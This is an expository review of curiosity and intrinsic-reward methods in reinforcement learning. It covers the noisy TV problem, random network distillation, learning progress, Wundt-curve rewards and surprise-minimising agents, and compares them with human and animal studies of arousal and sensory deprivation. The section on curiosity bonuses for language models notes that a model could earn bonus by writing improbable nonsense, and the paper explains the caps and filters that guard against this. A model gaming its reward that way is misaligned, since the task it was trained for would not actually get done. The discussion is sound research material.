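*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) used a simpler grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This made a prediction-error agent visit far fewer states. To fix this, the paper also trains the model to estimate how random each outcome is, and subtracts that estimate from the error. For the screen showing +1 or −1, the actual and expected errors are both 1, so the reward is zero. Agents with this correction explored almost as well with the noisy TV as without it.

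### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to use prediction error without asking the agent to predict the future. They start with a neural network that has random settings and never train it. This target network, f, turns any image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, trains on the images that the agent meets and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is its error on the current image, x:

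$$r^i = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the target network outputs 0.3 for the room, 0.8 for a picture of +1 and −0.5 for a picture of −1. The second network has only these three numbers to learn, and once it has learned them, the bonus is close to zero in both places. The agent still can't predict which number the screen will show next, but the bonus doesn't depend on that prediction. A screen of static is harder because each look shows a picture the network has not trained on. The bonus falls only as far as the network can generalise from one pattern of static to another.

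Much of the testing took place in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent may need hundreds of correct steps to get from one reward to the next. The table shows average scores at the end of training.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with no curiosity bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state | 400 |

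The agent in the last row ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so near a doorway the agent could not tell whether one more step would take it into the next room. This made the doorway an unintended noisy TV, and the curious agent did worse than an agent with no curiosity.

The best agents trained with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with 15 for an earlier agent that used pseudo-counts. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, two of the six games tested, and in Pitfall! no agent scored above zero.

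The method is weak at long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and to finish it an agent must save two keys for the last two doors. Opening an earlier door brings an immediate reward, and the novelty bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it. The size of the bonus is also hard to interpret. *Flipping Coins* points out that nobody can predict how quickly the bonus will fall with repeated visits, because that depends on how the network learns.

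### Learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber concluded in 1991 that an agent should receive reward for improvements in its predictions instead of for its errors. In the simplest form of his theory, the reward is

$$r^i_{t+1} = C(p_t, h) - C(p_{t+1}, h)$$

where C is the error of a model, p_t is the model before learning from the latest observation, p_{t+1} is the model afterwards, and h is the agent's whole history, including that observation.

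Using the whole history prevents a false impression of progress. Suppose the model guesses 0 for the screen, sees +1, and moves its guess to 0.01. Its squared error for that observation falls from 1 to 0.98, which looks like learning. But for the next −1, the error will be 1.02. Over a long history with equal numbers of +1 and −1, the new guess is no better than the old one.

The room's appearance never changes, so comparing the error on a single visit before and after learning is enough. The table shows the results alongside those of the other methods.

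| Reward | Fixed room: 1st, 4th and 100th visit | Random screen: 1st, 4th and 100th look |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, with β = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Squared prediction error | 1, 0.06, 0.0001 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Random network distillation | Falls towards 0 at an unknown rate | Falls towards 0 at an unknown rate |
| Learning progress | 0.75, 0.02, almost 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The zero values for the screen assume that the model already makes the best possible guess. A real model may make a little progress before it reaches that point. Learning progress therefore eventually falls to zero in both places, and the agent has no reason to stay in either.

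Information gain is a closely related reward. Schmidhuber's 1995 version measured the change in the agent's estimated probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula. In their scheme, an agent that starts with equal probabilities for +1 and −1 raises the probability of +1 to 0.75 after seeing it once, for a gain of 0.14. After 100 looks split evenly between the two, the next look moves the probability only from 0.5 to 0.505, for a gain of 0.00005. A first visit to the fixed room would also give 0.14 if the agent thought the room might look one of two ways, so at first the agent can't tell a learnable place from a random one.

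Gruaz and colleagues compared agents in simulated worlds of 100 states, which included a room where actions had random results. Their behaviour after long training depended on the reward:

- Agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the random room.
- Agents seeking information gain explored effectively, but their reward then fell to zero everywhere and their choices drifted towards random ones.
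- Agents seeking novelty kept visiting all the states about equally often.

The novelty seekers didn't run out of reward because Gruaz and colleagues define novelty by a state's share of all visits, not its total number of visits. If an agent divides its time evenly among 100 states, each state's share is 1 per cent and its novelty is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, however long the agent has been there. Whether an agent's interest in a familiar world ever fades therefore depends on whether novelty is calculated from shares or totals.

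Learning progress also has practical problems. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues objected that comparing a model just before and just after one experience could be sensitive to chance. Their method divides situations into regions and sends the agent towards regions where it expects to make progress. Schmidhuber replied that his systems already handled random fluctuations and that Oudeyer's method, which looks only one step ahead, would choose a small immediate gain over a much larger one later.

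Computing time was a more serious obstacle. Testing a model on its entire history takes longer as the history grows, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* has since proposed one, which subtracts the current model's error from the error expected of its previous version. In tests on images of handwritten digits and on Atari games, the method worked well with and without added noise, while existing methods did worse when noise was added.

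### Weighing the bonus against the task

Curiosity can have a large influence even when its bonus is multiplied by a small weight before being added to the extrinsic reward. The researchers behind the noisy TV maze also tested agents on Atari games with rare rewards, giving the game's reward a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01, without tuning either. The bonus improved scores in four of the five games.

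With the same weights, a prediction-error agent would receive a reward of 0.01 each time it looked at the random screen. If the discount factor is 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the game is worth only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, if it is 200 steps away. The agent should therefore stay at the screen, even though each look gives only a hundredth of the goal's reward.

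The same arithmetic explains how curiosity can lead an agent through dull places. Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, show that in most methods a state's value combines its own novelty with the value of the states that follow it. A familiar corridor is therefore worth walking down if it leads to unexplored rooms.

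*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never goes away can leave the agent with a suboptimal policy for the task. One solution is to reduce the bonus's weight over time. In random network distillation, the bonus shrinks as the second network learns, but its scale can still vary greatly between games and during training. The method therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total curiosity reward varies.

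They also gave the two kinds of reward separate discount factors (γ). The agent performed better when it looked further ahead for points (0.999) than for novelty (0.99), and raising the novelty factor to 0.999 made the results worse. A single value of γ therefore can't describe how far ahead such an agent looks.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

The systems from 2017 and 2018 learned to play games. More recent work applies the same ideas to language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer might earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) notes that a model's answers can become more alike as training continues, and a curiosity bonus is meant to keep the model trying different approaches.

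*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that surprise it. The bonus is based on perplexity, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. The method multiplies the bonus by a scaling factor, caps the result at a fraction of the size of the ordinary reward, and adds it to that reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the cap is a quarter, the most surprising correct answer gets 1.25. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus. CDE's second signal is the disagreement among several networks that estimate how much reward to expect, according to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026).

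The cap is there because the model could otherwise earn reward by writing improbable nonsense, or might never settle on a good way of answering. A model that writes random digits gives each one a probability of 1/10, so its surprise is about 2.3 per digit however long it trains. This is the noisy TV problem with the model's own text in place of the television. The paper on the maze experiment had already warned that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

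*Count Counts* (2025) adapts the older idea of counting visits. Its bonus measures the model's uncertainty about the total reward still to come, with that uncertainty added up over the remaining steps. A bonus on too many tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces) made training unstable and encouraged aimless exploration, so the method ignores isolated spikes and keeps longer stretches of text with a high bonus. It also ignores irrelevant material, such as Python code in a maths problem when the model cannot run it. The method then weights the remaining bonus and adds it to the measure of how good the answer was.

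*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards reasoning steps that the model considered unlikely, and adds this bonus to a reward for reasoning consistent with the final answer. A penalty keeps a few very improbable tokens from dominating. The cap, the filter and the penalty all stop the bonus from outweighing the other rewards. In a game, repeated visits shrink the bonus, but a language model can keep producing surprising text indefinitely.

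In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, an agent that is uncertain about an unfamiliar phone app looks up information and writes a reference card for the app. The agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and gets no reward for being uncertain. This is closer to regulation than any of the bonuses above.

### Habituation without a preferred level

None of the four kinds of reward peaks at a middle level of the quantity it is based on. More prediction error always gives a larger reward, and so does more learning progress. The visit-count bonus has a maximum, β, but the agent gets it on the first visit, when novelty is highest. No state is so new that the bonus falls or becomes a penalty. The rewards therefore fail the tests for a preferred level and for an aversion to too much stimulation.

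In an endless row of new rooms, a count-based agent with β = 1 earns a reward of 1 for each new room. After 10,000 rooms, it still prefers a new room to an old one, whereas an agent with an optimal level of arousal would eventually turn back. Similarly, the tourist in Gustafsson and colleagues' theory might want a familiar dish by dinner time, but a count-based agent would order one it had never tried.

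Stimulation falls when the agent stays in one place, but only because the agent learns. This resembles habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. Jaegle and colleagues compare it to repetition suppression, in which cells in the visual areas of a primate's brain fire less when an image is familiar. Habituation applies to a particular stimulus, so getting used to one room does not make the next one less attractive. If arousal were regulated, the response would depend on total stimulation, and an exciting morning should reduce the appetite for anything new in the afternoon.

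Even the comparison with habituation is imperfect. Repetition suppression after a single viewing lasts from minutes to hours, so an image can become novel again. A visit count never goes down, so a room the agent left a million steps ago gives no more reward than it did when the agent left. The share-of-visits formula Gruaz and colleagues use does let novelty recover, because a state's share shrinks while the agent is elsewhere.

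Reducing the curiosity bonus's weight over time or capping the bonus doesn't create a preferred level of surprise either. A schedule weakens curiosity as training goes on, whether the agent has spent that time in busy or empty places. With a cap, extreme surprise gives no more reward than moderate surprise, but the agent still has no reason to avoid extreme surprise.

An agent rewarded for learning progress can behave in a way that looks most like optimal arousal. Schmidhuber observes that a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring to such an agent, since it can improve its predictions in neither. A graph of the time it spends in each place against the place's unpredictability would probably show an inverted U, like Wundt's curve. Some earlier theorists of art had proposed an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information, and one put it at about 37 per cent. Schmidhuber's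 theory needs no such ratio, because the agent leaves either place when it stops learning there.

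## Rewards that prefer a middle level of novelty

Some designers reward agents directly for encountering a preferred level of novelty or surprise. These agents can behave much like agents rewarded for learning progress, and people who are curious for either reason can also behave alike.

### The Wundt curve as a reward function

Around 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero built agents that searched for interesting designs. *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* describes one that explored the looping patterns a spirograph draws. The agent sorted the patterns it had seen into a map of typical examples and measured a new pattern's novelty as its pixel-by-pixel difference from the closest example.

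To turn novelty into interest, Saunders and Gero used a version of Wundt's inverted U. Wu gives the formula:

$$H = \frac{R_{max}}{1+e^{-\rho_R(n-R_{min})}} - \frac{P_{max}}{1+e^{-\rho_P(n-P_{min})}}$$

Here n is novelty and H is interest. Each fraction is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to a maximum and reaches half that maximum at its threshold. The first sigmoid is a reward with maximum R_max and threshold R_min, and the second is a punishment with maximum P_max and threshold P_min. The two ρ values set how steeply the curves rise. Because the punishment has the higher threshold, interest rises with novelty at first, then falls once the punishment grows faster than the reward.

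The table shows results for two invented agents that differ only in their punishment threshold. Both have slopes of 10, a reward height of 1, a reward threshold of 0.3 and a punishment height of 1.2.

| Novelty | Interest, punishment threshold 0.7 | Interest, punishment threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

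The agent with the lower threshold would give up as much as 0.19 points of other reward to see a completely familiar pattern instead of a completely new one. It therefore has a preferred level of novelty and finds too much aversive. But the formula has no matching penalty for too little novelty. A familiar pattern still earns the agent 0.05, so if it stares at the same image forever, it loses only the rewards it could have earned elsewhere.

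The agent is averse to overload only because the punishment's height is greater than the reward's. If both heights are 1, its interest in a completely new pattern is about +0.05, so it has no reason to give up anything to get away from the pattern.

The agent with the higher threshold is a simple model of a high sensation seeker. Its interest peaks at a novelty of about 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the other agent, and it finds even a completely new pattern slightly rewarding. This matches the version of Zuckerman's theory in which high seekers have a higher optimum. However, moving only one threshold also raises the height of the peak from 0.74 to 0.90, so the agent finds novelty more rewarding in general. Moving both thresholds by the same amount would shift the peak without making it higher.

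Saunders and Gero used differences like these in *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), which simulated a society of agents searching for novel artworks. Each agent's interest peaked at its own level of novelty. Agents could share works they found interesting and reward each other for finding them. The agents formed cliques, so the position of an agent's peak affected which agents it interacted with as well as which works it liked.

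The curve sets the reward for each pattern separately, so an agent that sees twenty equally novel patterns in a row gets as much reward for the twentieth as for the first. The design agents therefore prefer a certain level of novelty in each pattern, which is narrower than preferring a certain level of arousal.

### Game characters and a Lego robot

Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher adapted the model to control characters in computer games. *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds* (Merrick, 2008) tested it in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop. The characters' only reward was interest, which came from changes such as a log appearing in their inventory.

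Novelty followed a model of habituation:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha\,[N(0) - N(t)] - \varsigma(t)$$

N is the novelty of a type of event, and ς is a signal that switches on when the event occurs and lowers its novelty. When the event stops, the term with α raises novelty back towards its starting value, N(0). The constant τ sets how quickly novelty changes. Visit counts never go down, so novelty based on them alone can't recover. Under this rule, a character that has been chopping wood for a long time can find mining novel again.

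Merrick doubled the novelty values to give a scale from 0 to 2, and set both slopes to 10, the thresholds to 0.5 and 1.5, and both heights to 1. With these settings, interest is about 0.99 at the middle of the scale and 0.007 at each end. Merrick describes low interest in highly novel events as a kind of "caution in unfamiliar situations", but the reward at both ends is still just above zero, so the agent prefers a middle level of novelty without being averse to either extreme.

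In 20 runs of 50,000 steps, the interest-driven characters learned between 17 and 23 repeating patterns of behaviour. Characters rewarded for one task at a time, with occasional changes of task, learned about five. Two interest-driven characters with the same settings developed different occupations. One spent most of its time mining iron and forging weapons, and the other cut timber and made furniture.

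This makes stable individual differences harder to identify. Someone who watched only these two characters might think they had different temperaments, when they had the same reward function and different early experiences. To show that a difference comes from a parameter, a researcher would have to restart both agents many times and check whether the same one always became the blacksmith.

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, tried a similar reward on a crab-shaped Lego robot with two motors, this time with a curve that made very familiar experiences aversive. When Merrick removed that aversion, the robot never moved from its starting position. The reward for staying there fell to a tiny positive number, but untried postures had a starting value of zero, so staying put always had a slightly higher value.

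The robot stayed still partly because it took no random actions and did not assume that untried actions might be good. Changing either of these would probably have got it moving. Still, the result shows that failing to reward boredom can have very different consequences from punishing it.

Merrick also compared the curve with a plain novelty reward, running each five times for about half an hour. The novelty reward was at least as effective, even though the robot's sensors were noisy. Designers often favour a middle peak to protect against the noisy TV problem. Merrick suggests that the robot did not learn to pursue random readings because they did not recur consistently enough. The test was modest, since none of the rewards taught the robot to walk, but it gives little practical reason to build in an optimum.

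### Aiming for a chosen prediction error

Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007), describe a reward that peaks at a chosen prediction error:

$$r = C_1\, e^{-C_2 (E - E^*)^2}$$

E is the agent's current prediction error, and E* is the error that earns the most reward. C₁ sets the height of the peak and C₂ sets how narrow it is. If C₁ is 1, C₂ is 20 and E* is 0.25, the reward in the unchanging room from the earlier examples is almost 0 on the first visit. It peaks at 1 on the second visit, when the room is partly familiar and the error is 0.25, then falls to 0.50 by the fourth visit and 0.29 by the hundredth.

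The screen that shows +1 or −1 at random always produces a squared error of 1 and earns almost nothing, so the agent ignores it. But if the numbers are +0.5 and −0.5, the best guess is still 0 and the squared error is always 0.25. The agent then receives the maximum reward every time it looks, even though it can learn nothing from the screen. Rewarding a middle level of error protects an agent from randomness only when the randomness produces more or less error than that level.

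Kaplan and Oudeyer also noted that the designer has to guess E*, and that one value may not suit every part of an environment. An error of 0.25 might be trivial when the agent predicts how far it has travelled but large when it predicts whether a door will open.

Merrick's game characters had a second reward of this general kind. It peaked when a character's estimate of an action's value changed by a moderate amount, meaning that the character had learned something about a task but not too much. At each step, some characters received the larger of this reward and the reward for interest. After 50,000 steps, monsters appeared in the village and damaged the forge and the lathe. The characters rewarded for interest, with or without the second reward, then learned 7 to 12 new behaviours, including fighting the monsters and running away. Those with both rewards learned significantly more than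 those with the interest reward alone.

More recently, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld designed "Cautious Curiosity" to make an agent play Super Mario Bros. more like a person. They based it on the theory that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and on a study that found curiosity follows an inverted U as the gap grows. Their design assumes that human curiosity has this peak and copies it. If the peak in people comes from something else, such as how quickly they can learn, the agent could behave differently from people in unfamiliar situations.

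### Rewards for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the usual curiosity reward. Their method, whose name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states that it considers likely:

$$r = \log p(s)$$

The agent estimates p(s), the probability of state s, from its experience so far in the current episode, such as one game. Its reward is a novelty reward with the sign changed, so a state with a probability of one half earns −0.7, and a state with a probability of one in a hundred earns −4.6.

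Such an agent may do nothing in a quiet environment, but Berseth and colleagues studied unstable environments, where things change whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up in new configurations. Clearing rows keeps the board low and similar from one moment to the next, so an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise learns to play. Without any reward for the task itself, agents also learned to shoot enemies in Doom and to keep a simulated human body balanced at the edge of a cliff.

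The agent can also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the only safe room was beyond doors that changed location each episode. Looking for the doors was more surprising at first than staying put, but the agent learned to escape. The paper gives the example of building a shelter, which is unfamiliar work that makes life more predictable.

Surprise is clearly aversive, in the behavioural sense, to an agent that accepts a short-term loss to reduce it. But the agent doesn't prefer a middle level of surprise, because more predictable states always earn more reward. Judging by Hebb's bored students, human low sensation seekers are not like this. The dark room problem, in which agents settle in an empty, predictable place, is best considered alongside the question of whether deprivation is aversive.

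### An agent that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise

Agents that seek surprise do well in quiet environments, and agents that avoid it do well in chaotic ones. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built an agent that can seek or avoid surprise. It works differently from an agent that seeks stimulation when it has too little and calm when it has too much, although the two sound alike.

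Before training, the researchers let an agent act at random and measure the entropy of the states it encounters, meaning roughly how varied and unpredictable they are. The adaptive agent then repeats three steps:

1. At the start of an episode, it chooses whether to seek or avoid surprise for the whole episode.
2. During the episode, it receives −log p(s) if it is seeking surprise and log p(s) if it is avoiding it.
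3. At the end, it scores the choice by how far the episode's entropy, H, differed from the random agent's entropy, H_rand:

$$f = \left| \frac{H - H_{rand}}{H_{rand}} \right|$$

The agent chooses using a bandit algorithm, a standard method for making repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs. It favours the option with the better average score but sometimes tries the other in case its estimate is wrong.

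Suppose the random agent's entropy is 100. An episode that ends at 100 scores 0, one that ends at 130 scores 0.3, and one that ends at 60 scores 0.4. The scores form a V with its lowest point at 100. With a set point at 100, the score would instead be highest at 100 and fall on both sides. Hugessen and colleagues reward their agent for moving entropy away from the random agent's level, in whichever direction it can move it further. They chose this score because an agent that differs greatly from a random one must have some control over its surroundings.

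The researchers tested the agent in a maze that never changed, in Tetris, and in a world called Butterflies, where the agent could catch insects that moved at random. Catching them made the world more predictable. They also used simplified Atari games and one full Atari game, Freeway. The table compares the adaptive agent with agents that only sought or only avoided surprise.

| Environment | Only seeking surprise | Only avoiding surprise | Adaptive agent |
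|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Finds the goal | Stands still | Seeks surprise and finds the goal |
| Tetris | Does not survive consistently | Survives | Avoids surprise and survives |
| Butterflies, large map | Avoids the butterflies | Catches them | Avoids surprise and catches more than half |
| Butterflies, small map | Avoids the butterflies | Catches most of them | Seeks surprise and avoids them |
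| Atari Freeway | Scores well | Scores zero | Scores slightly better than the surprise seeker |

None of these agents received a reward for doing the task. In Tetris, avoiding surprise was even a better training signal than the game's own reward. In some of the simplified Atari games, including Seaquest and Space Invaders, controlling entropy had little to do with scoring, because skilled and random players experienced similar amounts of entropy.

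The Butterflies results show most clearly that the agent has no set point. On a crowded map, even random movements catch many butterflies, so the random agent's entropy is already fairly low, and the adaptive agent changes entropy more by leaving the butterflies alone. When butterflies are very scarce, the random agent catches hardly any, and the adaptive agent changes entropy more by catching nearly all of them. At densities in between, the two strategies change entropy by similar amounts, and the agent keeps switching between them. A person regulating their arousal would settle near their preferred level, whereas this agent switches because both strategies take it about equally far from the reference level.

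Hugessen and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the agent achieves high rewards in all the simple test environments. On small or crowded butterfly maps, the direction it could control best was the wrong one for the task. The agent also keeps its choice for an entire episode, up to 500 steps in Butterflies, so it can't switch to reducing surprise partway through if surprise gets too high.

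*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a newer method that avoids having to choose a direction. It uses a single reward with two parts. One part rewards novelty the agent can learn from, and the other penalizes random variation. The penalty grows more and more slowly as random variation increases, and it disappears if the agent's next steps are likely to lead to enough learnable novelty.

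An agent with this reward would retreat from a screen of static, so it avoids one kind of excessive stimulation. But no amount of learnable novelty would be too much for it. An endless series of unfamiliar, perfectly orderly rooms would never overwhelm it, though it might overwhelm a tired person. Another recent paper, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argues more generally that some intrinsic rewards may compensate for one another's weaknesses. Combining rewards can keep an agent from either extreme without giving it a preferred level of novelty in between.

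### How a middle preference can arise without an optimum

Learning is usually fastest on material of middling difficulty, because a learner soon masters easy material and makes little progress on very hard material in the time available. A learner that goes where it improves fastest will therefore prefer a middle level of difficulty, even though nobody has specified one.

Suppose the error on a task after t hours of practice is

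$$E(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where τ is larger for harder tasks. The speed of improvement at that moment is (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). The table shows the speed for a learner that has practised every task for the same number of hours.

| Task | Improvement per hour after 10 hours | Improvement per hour after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, τ = 1 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| Moderate, τ = 10 | 0.037 | 0.000005 |
| Hard, τ = 100 | 0.009 | 0.0037 |
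| Very hard, τ = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 |

The values in each column form an inverted U. The peak is at the moderate task after 10 hours and at the hard task after 100. In general, the fastest improvement comes from a task whose τ equals the hours already spent. The learner behaves like Dember, Earl and Paradise's rats, whose preferred level of complexity seemed to rise with experience. The rats could also have been following their rate of learning.

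Wu's survey groups information gain and learning progress with the Wundt-curve models because all of them draw an agent away from both boredom and what Wu calls anxiety. This grouping reasonably describes where the agents end up, but "anxiety" is too strong a word. An agent rewarded only for learning progress would be indifferent between a dull room and a screen of static, whereas the first Wundt-curve agent would give up some reward to stay in the dull room and avoid the static.

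In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), Rachit Dubey and Tom Griffiths offered another explanation of the peak. They assumed that curiosity helps people prepare for situations they will meet later. On this assumption, the value of studying something depends on how much is left to learn about it and how likely it is to matter in the future.

In a simple version of the model, a person who has met something h times knows a fraction 1 − e^(−h) of what there is to know about it, so the value of another encounter is roughly e^(−h) times the chance of needing the knowledge. If everything is equally likely to matter, this value is highest for things the person has never met, and it is best simply to prefer novelty. But if things that have come up often are likely to come up again, the chance of needing them rises with h. The value is then proportional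 to h × e^(−h), which is 0 at h = 0, 0.37 at h = 1 and 0.07 at h = 4. The same person should therefore show a simple preference for novelty in the first environment and an inverted U in the second.

Dubey and Griffiths found in experiments that the relationship between people's confidence and their curiosity changed with the type of environment. This is hard to explain if the peak reflects a fixed personal optimum, since people's nervous systems had not changed. Arousal theorists could reply that situations in which knowledge matters are also more arousing, but they would need to measure arousal to show it.

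### What infants and monkeys look at

Babies are useful for studying these explanations because they have had little time to learn what adults consider interesting. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, researchers showed infants sequences of events and recorded when they looked away. A statistical model estimated how likely each event was, given what the infant had already seen. The researchers measured each event's surprise in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. An event with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 32 has 5.

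Infants were more likely to look away when events were either very predictable or very surprising. The paper suggests that they may look away from surprising events because these are a sign that the sequence has no structure worth learning, or because they take too much effort to store in memory. The memory explanation is closer to optimal arousal theory, since the infant would be avoiding overload. The learning explanation doesn't require an optimum, so we can't tell from the inverted U alone which explanation is right.

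Monkeys show a similar pattern, though less consistently. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* measured how quickly the animals moved their eyes to each event. When the researchers based surprise on how often an event had occurred overall, the monkeys responded fastest to moderately surprising events, even after controlling for other influences. When they based it on which event had come just before, this pattern was weaker and mostly disappeared with the controls. Whether a peak appears, and where, can therefore depend on how researchers define surprise.

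Infants can also look longer at an improbable outcome instead of turning away. *Expecting the Unexpected* describes this as a baseline tendency, and developmental psychologists have long used it to find out what babies expect. In the paper's experiments, seeing an adult look surprised could weaken or even reverse the tendency. These results may fit an inverted U if a single odd outcome is only moderately surprising by the standards of the experiments in which infants looked away. Looking longer at one outcome is also a different response from continuing to watch a long sequence. But without a common scale of surprise, a researcher could place almost any result on either side of the peak.

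*Curiosity‐based learning in infants* notes that computer scientists have proposed many possible mechanisms for curiosity, including learning progress and prediction, but that there is comparatively little research on curiosity in infants. Several of these mechanisms would produce a preference for a middle level of novelty, so an agent may look at the same things as an infant for different reasons.

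### Telling a set point from learning progress

The most direct test is to offer something that has the preferred amount of unpredictability but can never be learned. Someone with a set point for surprise should stay with it, while someone following learning progress should leave once it is clear that they are not improving. The weaker random screen, with its constant error of 0.25, would work as this test for agents. For people, an experimenter could use two games with the same initial success rate, one with a hidden rule and one that is random.

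*Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) came close to this. Adults could choose freely among activities that ranged from easy to impossible to learn. They used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy, but the models that best explained their choices included learning progress as well as a preferred level of difficulty. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites this study alongside one that found that learning progress and novelty guide exploration in four-year-olds. If novelty has its own influence, learning progress can't fully explain exploration.

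*Causality in the human niche* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from research by Poli and colleagues and others: the speed at which uncertainty falls motivates people more than uncertainty itself. The evidence favours learning progress as an explanation of what people choose to study. It is less clear that learning progress explains why they go to parties or skydive, which people rarely do to learn. A regular skydiver may still want to jump years after they stopped improving.

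For that reason, a second test should change arousal without changing what there is to learn. An experimenter could play loud noise, give people caffeine or put them in an unfamiliar room, then let them choose between a familiar game and a new one. If total arousal has a set point, the extra stimulation should make people choose the familiar game more often. If people instead seek learning progress, their choices should not change unless the noise or caffeine makes learning easier or harder, so the experimenter would also have to measure learning. The drug experiments on sensation seekers changed arousal but did not include this choice.

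Agents are easier to test because researchers can read the reward function and control everything the agent sees. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses an environment in which observations can vary without giving the agent any evidence about the world. If an uninformative display shows one of four labels at random, each look gives an average surprise of 2 bits but no information gain. An agent with a set point for surprise would watch only if its preferred level was close to 2 bits. Changing the number of labels should therefore affect whether this agent watches, but not whether an information-seeking agent does.

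## Whether lack of stimulation is aversive to a curious agent

If people regulate their arousal, they should dislike too little stimulation as well as too much, and give something up to escape it. Psychologists tested this in the 1950s and 1960s by shutting volunteers in dark, quiet rooms for days. The volunteers generally hated it, though high scorers on the Sensation Seeking Scale (SSS) did not clearly hate it more than other people. A different kind of reward can reproduce this reaction in an agent, but ordinary curiosity rewards don't, because nothing in them builds up while the agent has nothing to do.

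### Isolation experiments

In *Stimulation Seeking Throughout Seven Days of Sensory Deprivation*, 40 enlisted men from the US Navy each lived alone for up to a week in a small, dark, quiet room with little to do. Another 20, the controls, also lived in the laboratory but had lights, recreational materials and an intercom for talking to one another. Of the 40 isolated men, 19 asked for early release, compared with 1 of the 20 controls. Living in the laboratory can't alone explain the difference, since the controls lived there too. But the isolated men had nobody to talk to, so they may have been lonely as well as bored.

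The men could listen to boring stock-market reports for an hour on days 1, 4 and 7. The isolated men listened significantly more than the controls on days 4 and 7, and the gap widened over time. How much a man listened on the first day, about six hours after isolation began, predicted whether he would later ask to leave.

*Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), a review of isolation research, describes three Navy experiments of this kind. Isolated men listened more as the days passed, while controls listened less. Dropouts probably don't explain the rise, because the men who left were likely the ones who had listened most on the first day, and their departure would have lowered the later averages.

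A group at the University of Pittsburgh measured the build-up more precisely by depriving volunteers of stimulation for different lengths of time, then letting them operate a device that played series of lights or sounds. The longer the deprivation, the more often they used the device, and the relationship was linear up to at least two days. Zubek reports that Jones, who led the group, concluded that people were seeking information more than complexity or change for its own sake. Jones also found that both very high and fairly low levels of information motivated people to respond in ways that kept the level in between. This is some of the best evidence for a set point, though for information and not for arousal in general.

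In a larger US Army study, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) randomly assigned 176 soldiers to a dark, soundproof cubicle for up to four days. All of them found it unpleasant, and more than a third asked to leave early. They grew steadily more restless during the daytime, and those who became very restless tended to ask for release soon afterwards. Isolated soldiers wanted meaningful sounds more than controls did, but meaningless noise annoyed them more.

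The soldiers' dislike of noise and the design of Hebb's original experiment are both awkward for a theory in which any stimulation helps an underaroused person. Hebb's students wore frosted goggles and heard a constant hum. Zubek points out that this method keeps the amount of light and sound near normal but removes the patterns. The students therefore had nothing to look at or listen to. A defender of arousal theory could reasonably reply that a constant hum soon stops being arousing, but researchers testing the theory would then have to measure arousal rather than infer it from the volume of the noise.

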